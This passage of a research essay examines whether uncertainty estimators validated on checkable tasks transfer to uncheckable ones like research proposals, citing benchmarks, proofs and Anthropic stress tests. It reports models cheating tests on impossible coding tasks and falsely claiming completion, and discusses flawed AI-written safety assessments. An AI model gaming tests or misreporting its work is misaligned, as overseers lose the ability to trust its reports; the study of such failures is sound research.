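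Generated tasks can produce more failures by requiring longer answers. If each item has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten items contains an error about 10% of the time, and one with 100 items about 63% of the time. The DNA experiment shows that errors are not independent, so the real figures will differ, but longer answers will still usually contain more errors.

Failures on a harder task may have different causes from failures on an easier one. A model might get a small product wrong because it made one multiplication error, and a large one because it lost track of the row. An estimator that detects the second kind of error could still miss the first. Planted errors and weaker models also provide plenty of failures, but not the ones that the strong model makes on the easy task. To study those, the researcher has to run the strong model thousands of times, which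 is practical only if checking each output takes little effort.

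## Whether results from checkable tasks hold for tasks that cannot be checked

Suppose an estimator has an AUROC of 0.85 on generated mathematics and code, and a TPR of 60% at 1% FPR. A funder now wants to use it on research proposals like the one about coral larvae, which no program can check. To rely on the earlier results, the funder has to accept five premises:

1. The verifier's verdicts were right.
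2. The estimator did not exploit features peculiar to the test environment.
3. Failures in proposals have similar causes to failures in the test tasks.
4. A high score means the same thing in both settings.
5. The base rate of failures and the threshold carry over.

A funder who only wants to read the most suspicious proposals first doesn't need the estimator's threshold to carry over from checkable tasks. The threshold does have to carry over to promise that the estimator will flag only 1% of good proposals. To predict how many of the flags will be right, the base rate of bad proposals must carry over too.

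### Wrong verdicts and shortcuts

A program that multiplies matrices is a nearly ideal source of labels, and other researchers can rerun it. Checking gets harder when the set of right answers is open-ended. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous players helps, but someone still has to look up any name that isn't on it. If the checker marks every unlisted name wrong, sequence probability can be credited with detecting failures that never happened, as it can when a checker rejects correct answers in unusual formats.

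A researcher can estimate how often the verifier errs, and whether its error rate varies with the estimator's score, by having someone use another method to re-check random samples from four groups of outputs: passed with high scores, passed with low scores, failed with high scores, and failed with low scores.

The best reason to think an estimator isn't exploiting the environment is that it was never trained on the environment's labels. But untrained scores can still benefit from accidental differences, such as in length, as sequence probability did on natural responses to IFEval prompts. Trained classifiers are more likely to exploit the environment, and Advani's classifiers lost much of their AUROC when transferred between airline and shop tasks. A more direct test is to alter something irrelevant to correctness, such as the tense of a solution, and see whether the scores change.

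### Whether failures have the same causes

The same model writes proofs and research proposals, so some of its weaknesses should show up in both. A model that loses track of the rows of a matrix may also lose track of the groups in an experiment. Proposals also contain parts, such as sample-size calculations, that can go wrong in the same way as a test problem.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give reasons to expect a different mix of failures in research, though they don't discuss uncertainty estimators. They worry that AI agents doing alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as intended) could produce a convincing but wrong assessment that a new system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

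Much of this research depends on judgments such as how well a laboratory test of honesty predicts a model's behavior after release, and people are systematically bad at some of these judgments. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. If developers train a model on human approval of its research, the training discourages errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some of the model's errors will also differ from human ones, so reviewers won't think to check for them. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", for instance, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

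Sound results can also combine into a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and a conclusion holds if at least one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be 20%.

These arguments matter for uncertainty scores because a misjudgment that training has rewarded will probably recur in every sample, while a slip in a long multiplication often changes from one attempt to the next. Chen and colleagues think most estimators measure self-consistency, and those that do would miss the repeated misjudgment. *The DECK Taxonomy* divides hallucinations into four types by whether the samples agree and whether the token probabilities are high, and reports that different combinations of estimators detect each type.

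The mix of failure types can change an estimator's TPR even if the estimator detects the same share of each type. Suppose it catches 80% of failures that vary between samples and 5% of stable ones, at the same FPR. In a test environment where 90% of failures vary, its TPR is 72.5%. On proposals where only 20% of failures vary, its TPR is 20%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mix is different but don't measure it, so how different it is remains an open question. They cite reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but they don't measure how often reviewers of research miss it.

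One reply is that science has progressed even though human research is also full of errors. Bowkis and colleagues answer that repeated testing corrects errors well in physics but less well in psychology, and that alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to find out whether they were wrong. Another reply, which they attribute to an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve performance on the rest. Bowkis and colleagues think models write well because people can judge writing, so this success doesn't extend to tasks that people judge badly. Even if broader training does improve capability on those tasks, uncertainty scores may not carry over, since a better model may make fewer errors but more stable ones.

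*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a colleague on the same institute's alignment team, drew further replies from readers. One pointed out that people also find alignment difficult without a measurable goal. Another suggested dividing the checking among specialists, but wouldn't rely on it when so much was at stake. Dividing the work would help with errors within one specialty but would do less about an assumption that all the specialists share.

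To compare causes directly, a researcher can collect proposals or papers whose errors were found later, sample the model's answers repeatedly on the disputed points, and measure how often they agree. Repeating this measurement on failures in the test environment shows whether the mix of causes is similar. But the collection omits undiscovered errors, so it will probably understate the share of errors that people tend to miss.

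### Questions with several right answers

When only one answer is right, disagreement between samples guarantees errors. If a model gives three different answers equally often, at least two thirds of its answers are wrong. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that high entropy limits the probability of every answer, including the right one. Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be consistently wrong. Such errors will be uncommon only if the model is accurate on average and often confident.

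Neither guarantee holds when a question has several right answers. One of their questions asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, which consists of heat, fuel and oxygen. A model that names each of these a third of the time is always right and has an entropy of 1.10. A second model, answering a question with only one right answer, gives that answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half. Its entropy is lower, at 0.69. Any entropy threshold that flags the second model's answers therefore also flags the first model's.

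Tomov and colleagues also prove that no function of the model's answer distribution can tell these situations apart in general, because any distribution matches one possible truth exactly and is far from another. An estimator needs more than the distribution, such as the question itself or the model's activations.

The experimental results are more complicated, partly because the experiments give models different tasks. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) introduced one of the first benchmarks for this problem, with 2,042 questions that each ask for all the right answers, such as who judged the first season of "Britain's Got Talent". Across models from 2023 and 2024, the average AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.66 on questions with one answer to 0.61 on these questions, but that of agreement between repeated responses barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.78.

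Yang and colleagues concluded that response consistency works even when there are many right answers. This conclusion doesn't extend to requests where any one answer will do. A model asked to name all the judges in a group can give the same complete list every time if it knows them, so its samples should agree. If it were asked to name just one, it could give a different correct answer each time.

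In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) took questions from MAQA and removed this advantage by rewriting each one in three ways. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third omits a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 estimators on five models, with 539 questions of each type, and used PRR, the measure based on rejecting the most uncertain outputs first. GPT-5 labeled the answers. The table shows four of the estimators. Semantic density combines the probabilities of sampled answers with their similarity in meaning.

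| Estimator | PRR, one right answer | PRR, any of several answers | PRR, one-answer questions mixed with ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 estimators did worse when several answers were acceptable, although the models were about as accurate as before. The performance of stated confidence fell the most, which is surprising because its definition doesn't depend on the number of right answers. The drop was severe for Llama 3.3 70B, but GPT-4.1's stated confidence remained competitive.

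The comparison has two weaknesses. Rewriting a question to have only one answer adds detail, so the versions differ in more than the number of answers. The labels come from a judge working from a list that may be incomplete.

Ambiguous questions have the opposite effect on the scores. The models almost never asked what the user meant. They picked one interpretation and answered it confidently, with lower uncertainty scores than for wrong answers to clear questions. Goloburda and colleagues counted these answers as failures, which suits a user who wants the model to ask for clarification. A user who accepts any reasonable interpretation would label many of them differently.

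None of these PRRs is close to zero, yet Tomov and colleagues report that estimators perform little better than chance. The main reason may be that these researchers measure error against a different target. They estimate how often each right answer should appear from how often it occurs with the question's subject in a body of text, which gives 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They define the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p*(c) ln (p*(c)/p(c)), where p* is this distribution and p is the model's. A model that answers "heat" 98% of the time and each of the others 1% has a large error of 1.9, even though all three answers are correct. The results of Goloburda and colleagues are more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a particular answer is wrong.

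Adding information about the question seems to help predict errors. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions, another for clear ones, and a separate model to weight the two. They report gains of more than ten points of PRR for some individual scores. They also found that uncertainty scores detect ambiguity poorly. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, a set of naturally ambiguous questions, each score detected ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for classifiers on the model's activations. This is consistent with the proof that the answer distribution alone cannot show whether a question is ambiguous.

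Their results also raise doubts about ordinary benchmarks. They estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, though a language model decided which questions to label as ambiguous.

A researcher can test whether a high score means the same thing in a new setting by narrowing the request and checking how the score changes. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarifying ambiguous questions greatly reduced the model's uncertainty but had little effect when the model lacked the knowledge. If the coral proposal's score falls sharply once the request names the species, the method and the hypothesis, much of the original score probably reflected the number of acceptable proposals.

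### Thresholds without known good outputs

A base rate measured on test problems is unlikely to be right for proposals, but this matters little if the user can estimate the new rate. The threshold is a bigger problem, because setting it at a 1% false positive rate takes a few hundred outputs known to be good, and on a fuzzy task nobody can be certain which outputs are good.

Without labels, the user can observe only the share of outputs that the estimator flags, which is

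π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR.

Suppose the estimator from the funder's example flags 30% of proposals. If its TPR is still 60% and its FPR is still 1%, about 49% of the proposals are failures. But it would also flag 30% if only 5% were failures and its FPR had risen to 28%. In the first case, 98% of the flags are right, and in the second only 10% are. Having experts check twenty randomly chosen flagged proposals would easily distinguish the cases, even if the experts made some mistakes. Also checking a sample of unflagged proposals would show whether the TPR had changed.

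### Anthropic's stress tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of getting truthful judgments from a model on tasks that people can't supervise. The experiments show that methods that do well on standard benchmarks can do poorly when several conditions change. These methods rate whether a given statement is true, while uncertainty scores estimate whether the model's own output failed. The results are still useful here because researchers had validated the methods on labeled data but intended them for tasks without labels.

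Some of the methods use no labels. Others train on easy statements, such as claims about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the result also works on harder ones. The experiments changed one condition at a time.

| Data | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | One of two solutions, chosen at random, has a character's approval, extra punctuation or a different tense | Accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points with approval, but stayed within 5 points with punctuation and 2 with tense |
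| LIAR (political statements) | Statements also have a political leaning unrelated to their truth | When asked about truth, all methods except one kind of ensemble followed political leaning more closely |
| Civil Comments (comments on news) | Comments can be toxic as well as sexually explicit | When asked about explicitness, all methods except one followed toxicity about as closely or more so |
| Ctrl-Z (sequences of computer commands) | 99% or 100% of training examples are safe | No method had an AUROC above 0.75, except training on easy statements, which had 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B |
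| GSM8K and Political Ideologies | Half the statements are political opinions with no factual answer | Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but were about as confident about the opinions |

In the last test, a good method would give the mathematical solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in the middle, so nearly all the variance in the scores would come from the mathematics. For every method, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variance, where 50% would mean no difference in confidence between the two. One method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

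Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick up whatever feature is most salient to the model. This is plausible, but they infer salience from the same drops in performance that salience is supposed to explain. The explanation is therefore of little use for predicting which features will cause trouble on a new task.

Imbalanced training data was less consistently harmful than expected. Two of the unsupervised methods did at least as well when trained only on wrong GSM8K solutions as when trained on a balanced set, but significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions. Results on Ctrl-Z were already poor with balanced data, which Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attribute partly to features such as answer length.

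The experiments used two Llama 3.1 models that did not write out their reasoning, and some of the data is artificial. Several methods failed on the mixed set because they learned to tell mathematics from politics, which would be less of a problem if all the statements looked alike. But someone without labels would not have seen the failures. Canavan and colleagues warn that on real tasks beyond human supervision, a bad method might go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. The mix of mathematics and opinions would also be an easy way to test uncertainty estimators.

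### What a checkable task can stand in for

Tasks can be difficult to check for quite different reasons, and a verifiable environment represents some of them much better than others.

| Why the task is difficult to check | Example | Possible stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes a lot of work | Reading a long program for bugs | A program with thorough tests, which the assessor can't see |
| The outcome comes later | Predicting the result of an experiment | An experiment that finished after the model's training data ended |
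| Most people misjudge it | Assessing a specialized argument | A task that experts can judge but other people can't |
| Observing the outcome is dangerous | Deciding whether a very capable AI system is safe to release | A test on a weaker system |
| There is no agreed standard | Deciding whether a proposal is important | None for the overall verdict |

Among tasks that are hard to check, those that can be checked with a lot of work are the easiest to represent in an evaluation. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that an answer key or a good set of tests can make a tedious check quick. A researcher can build such a key for a few hundred tasks and use it to test estimators intended for thousands of similar ones.

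Danger can also prevent researchers from checking an outcome directly. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes outcome-based tasks in which a developer could train a model to increase the value of a virtual trading account, then a real account, then a whole company. Each step measures the goal more directly and risks more money. For an AI system that might cause a catastrophe, the most direct test is unacceptable, so researchers have to rely on safer tests that may not measure what they care about. An uncertainty estimator can be accurate about the results of those tests and still be uninformative about the outcome.

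If competent people disagree about the standard for judging a task, requiring an exact verdict would change the task. An environment can represent the parts of a proposal that have clear criteria, such as whether its statistics are correct. The estimator can at best predict how people will judge the proposal's importance, and their disagreement limits how accurate those predictions can be.

### Hiding the verdict

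A researcher can connect the two settings by treating a checkable task as if nobody could check it:

1. Have the model produce outputs, record the uncertainty scores, and keep the verifier's verdicts hidden.
2. Ask a limited assessor to label the same outputs. This could be a person who reads code without running it, or a language model without the reference answer.
3. Calculate AUROC and the TPR at 1% FPR with the assessor's labels.
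4. Reveal the verdicts, calculate both measures again, and compare.

Ielanskyi and colleagues did something similar when they ranked estimators using exact checks and then using judges' labels. The design can also show why the results differ, because the exact checks identify which of the judges' labels are wrong.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 outputs are failures. The assessor misses 60 of them and never marks a good output as a failure. Estimator X gives higher scores than any good output to 70% of the failures the assessor noticed and 70% of those it missed. Estimator Y does this for 80% of the failures the assessor noticed and none of those it missed. Both score the remaining failures like good outputs.

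| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC with exact verdicts | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| AUROC with the assessor's labels | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| AUROC expected if label errors were unrelated to the score | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| TPR at 1% FPR with exact verdicts | 70% | 64% |
| TPR at 1% FPR with the assessor's labels | 13% | 80% |

A researcher who had only the assessor's labels would choose Y. The shrinkage formula for random label errors gives the expected AUROC, using the known share of failures among the outputs the assessor passed (60 of 760). X matches its expected AUROC exactly. Y exceeds its expected AUROC by 0.11, which measures how much it gains from sharing the assessor's mistakes. If Y later leads on proposals labeled by a similar assessor, the researcher has a reason to distrust that lead.

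Repeating the test with assessors of different ability would help show how far to trust a ranking that depends on unaided reviewers. Such a ranking deserves little trust if the order changes as soon as the assessor loses the reference answer, and more if the order stays the same even with quite weak assessors.

The design should also reproduce the selection that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Suppose half of a model's outputs fail and the assessor misses 10% of failures. If the researcher discards every output that the assessor rejects, about 9% of the remaining outputs are failures that the assessor accepted. The assessor's labels for these outputs include no failures, so the researcher cannot compute either measure from them, but can still use the hidden verdicts to test whether an estimator can find the remaining failures.

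Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of stand-in for research on supervising AI agents, and both would work here. In the first, experts judge tasks that non-experts judge badly. In the second, the verdict comes from completed research that the model has had no access to. Both are closer to real research than code or matrices are, but their verdicts are less certain. Experts can make the same mistake, and published projects may include too many successes.

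A comparison made on checkable tasks carries over to fuzzy tasks only if the assessor makes similar mistakes on both. When a programmer misses a bug because nobody ran the code, the mistake is different from one that a whole field makes by accepting a false assumption. A test with a hidden answer key can reproduce a field-wide mistake only if somebody has already discovered it.

### What failures and successes show

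An estimator that fails in a verifiable environment, with reliable labels and enough outputs, does not work on every task. Whether it will also fail on proposals depends on why it failed. Semantic entropy has trouble when many different answers are acceptable. Proposals have an extremely wide range of acceptable answers, so a failure for this reason is strong evidence against using semantic entropy on them. A score may also fail on matrices because the model copies its result from earlier reasoning. That failure is much weaker evidence about a proposal written without such a step.

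An estimator can succeed on several kinds of task and still fail on many others. Suppose it works on six kinds chosen at random from all kinds. An estimator that fails on 39% of all kinds would still have a 5% chance of passing all six, and testing thousands more outputs from the same six kinds would not change this. With 20 kinds, an estimator that fails on 14% of all kinds would have the same 5% chance.

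Real environments aren't a random sample of tasks either. *benchmarking real work* argues that existing evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks, and verifiable environments exclude them by design. Adding another checkable task is therefore most useful if it shares a property with the uncheckable task that might make the estimator fail. For proposals, that could mean a task with many acceptable answers, or one where the model repeats the same mistake in every sample.
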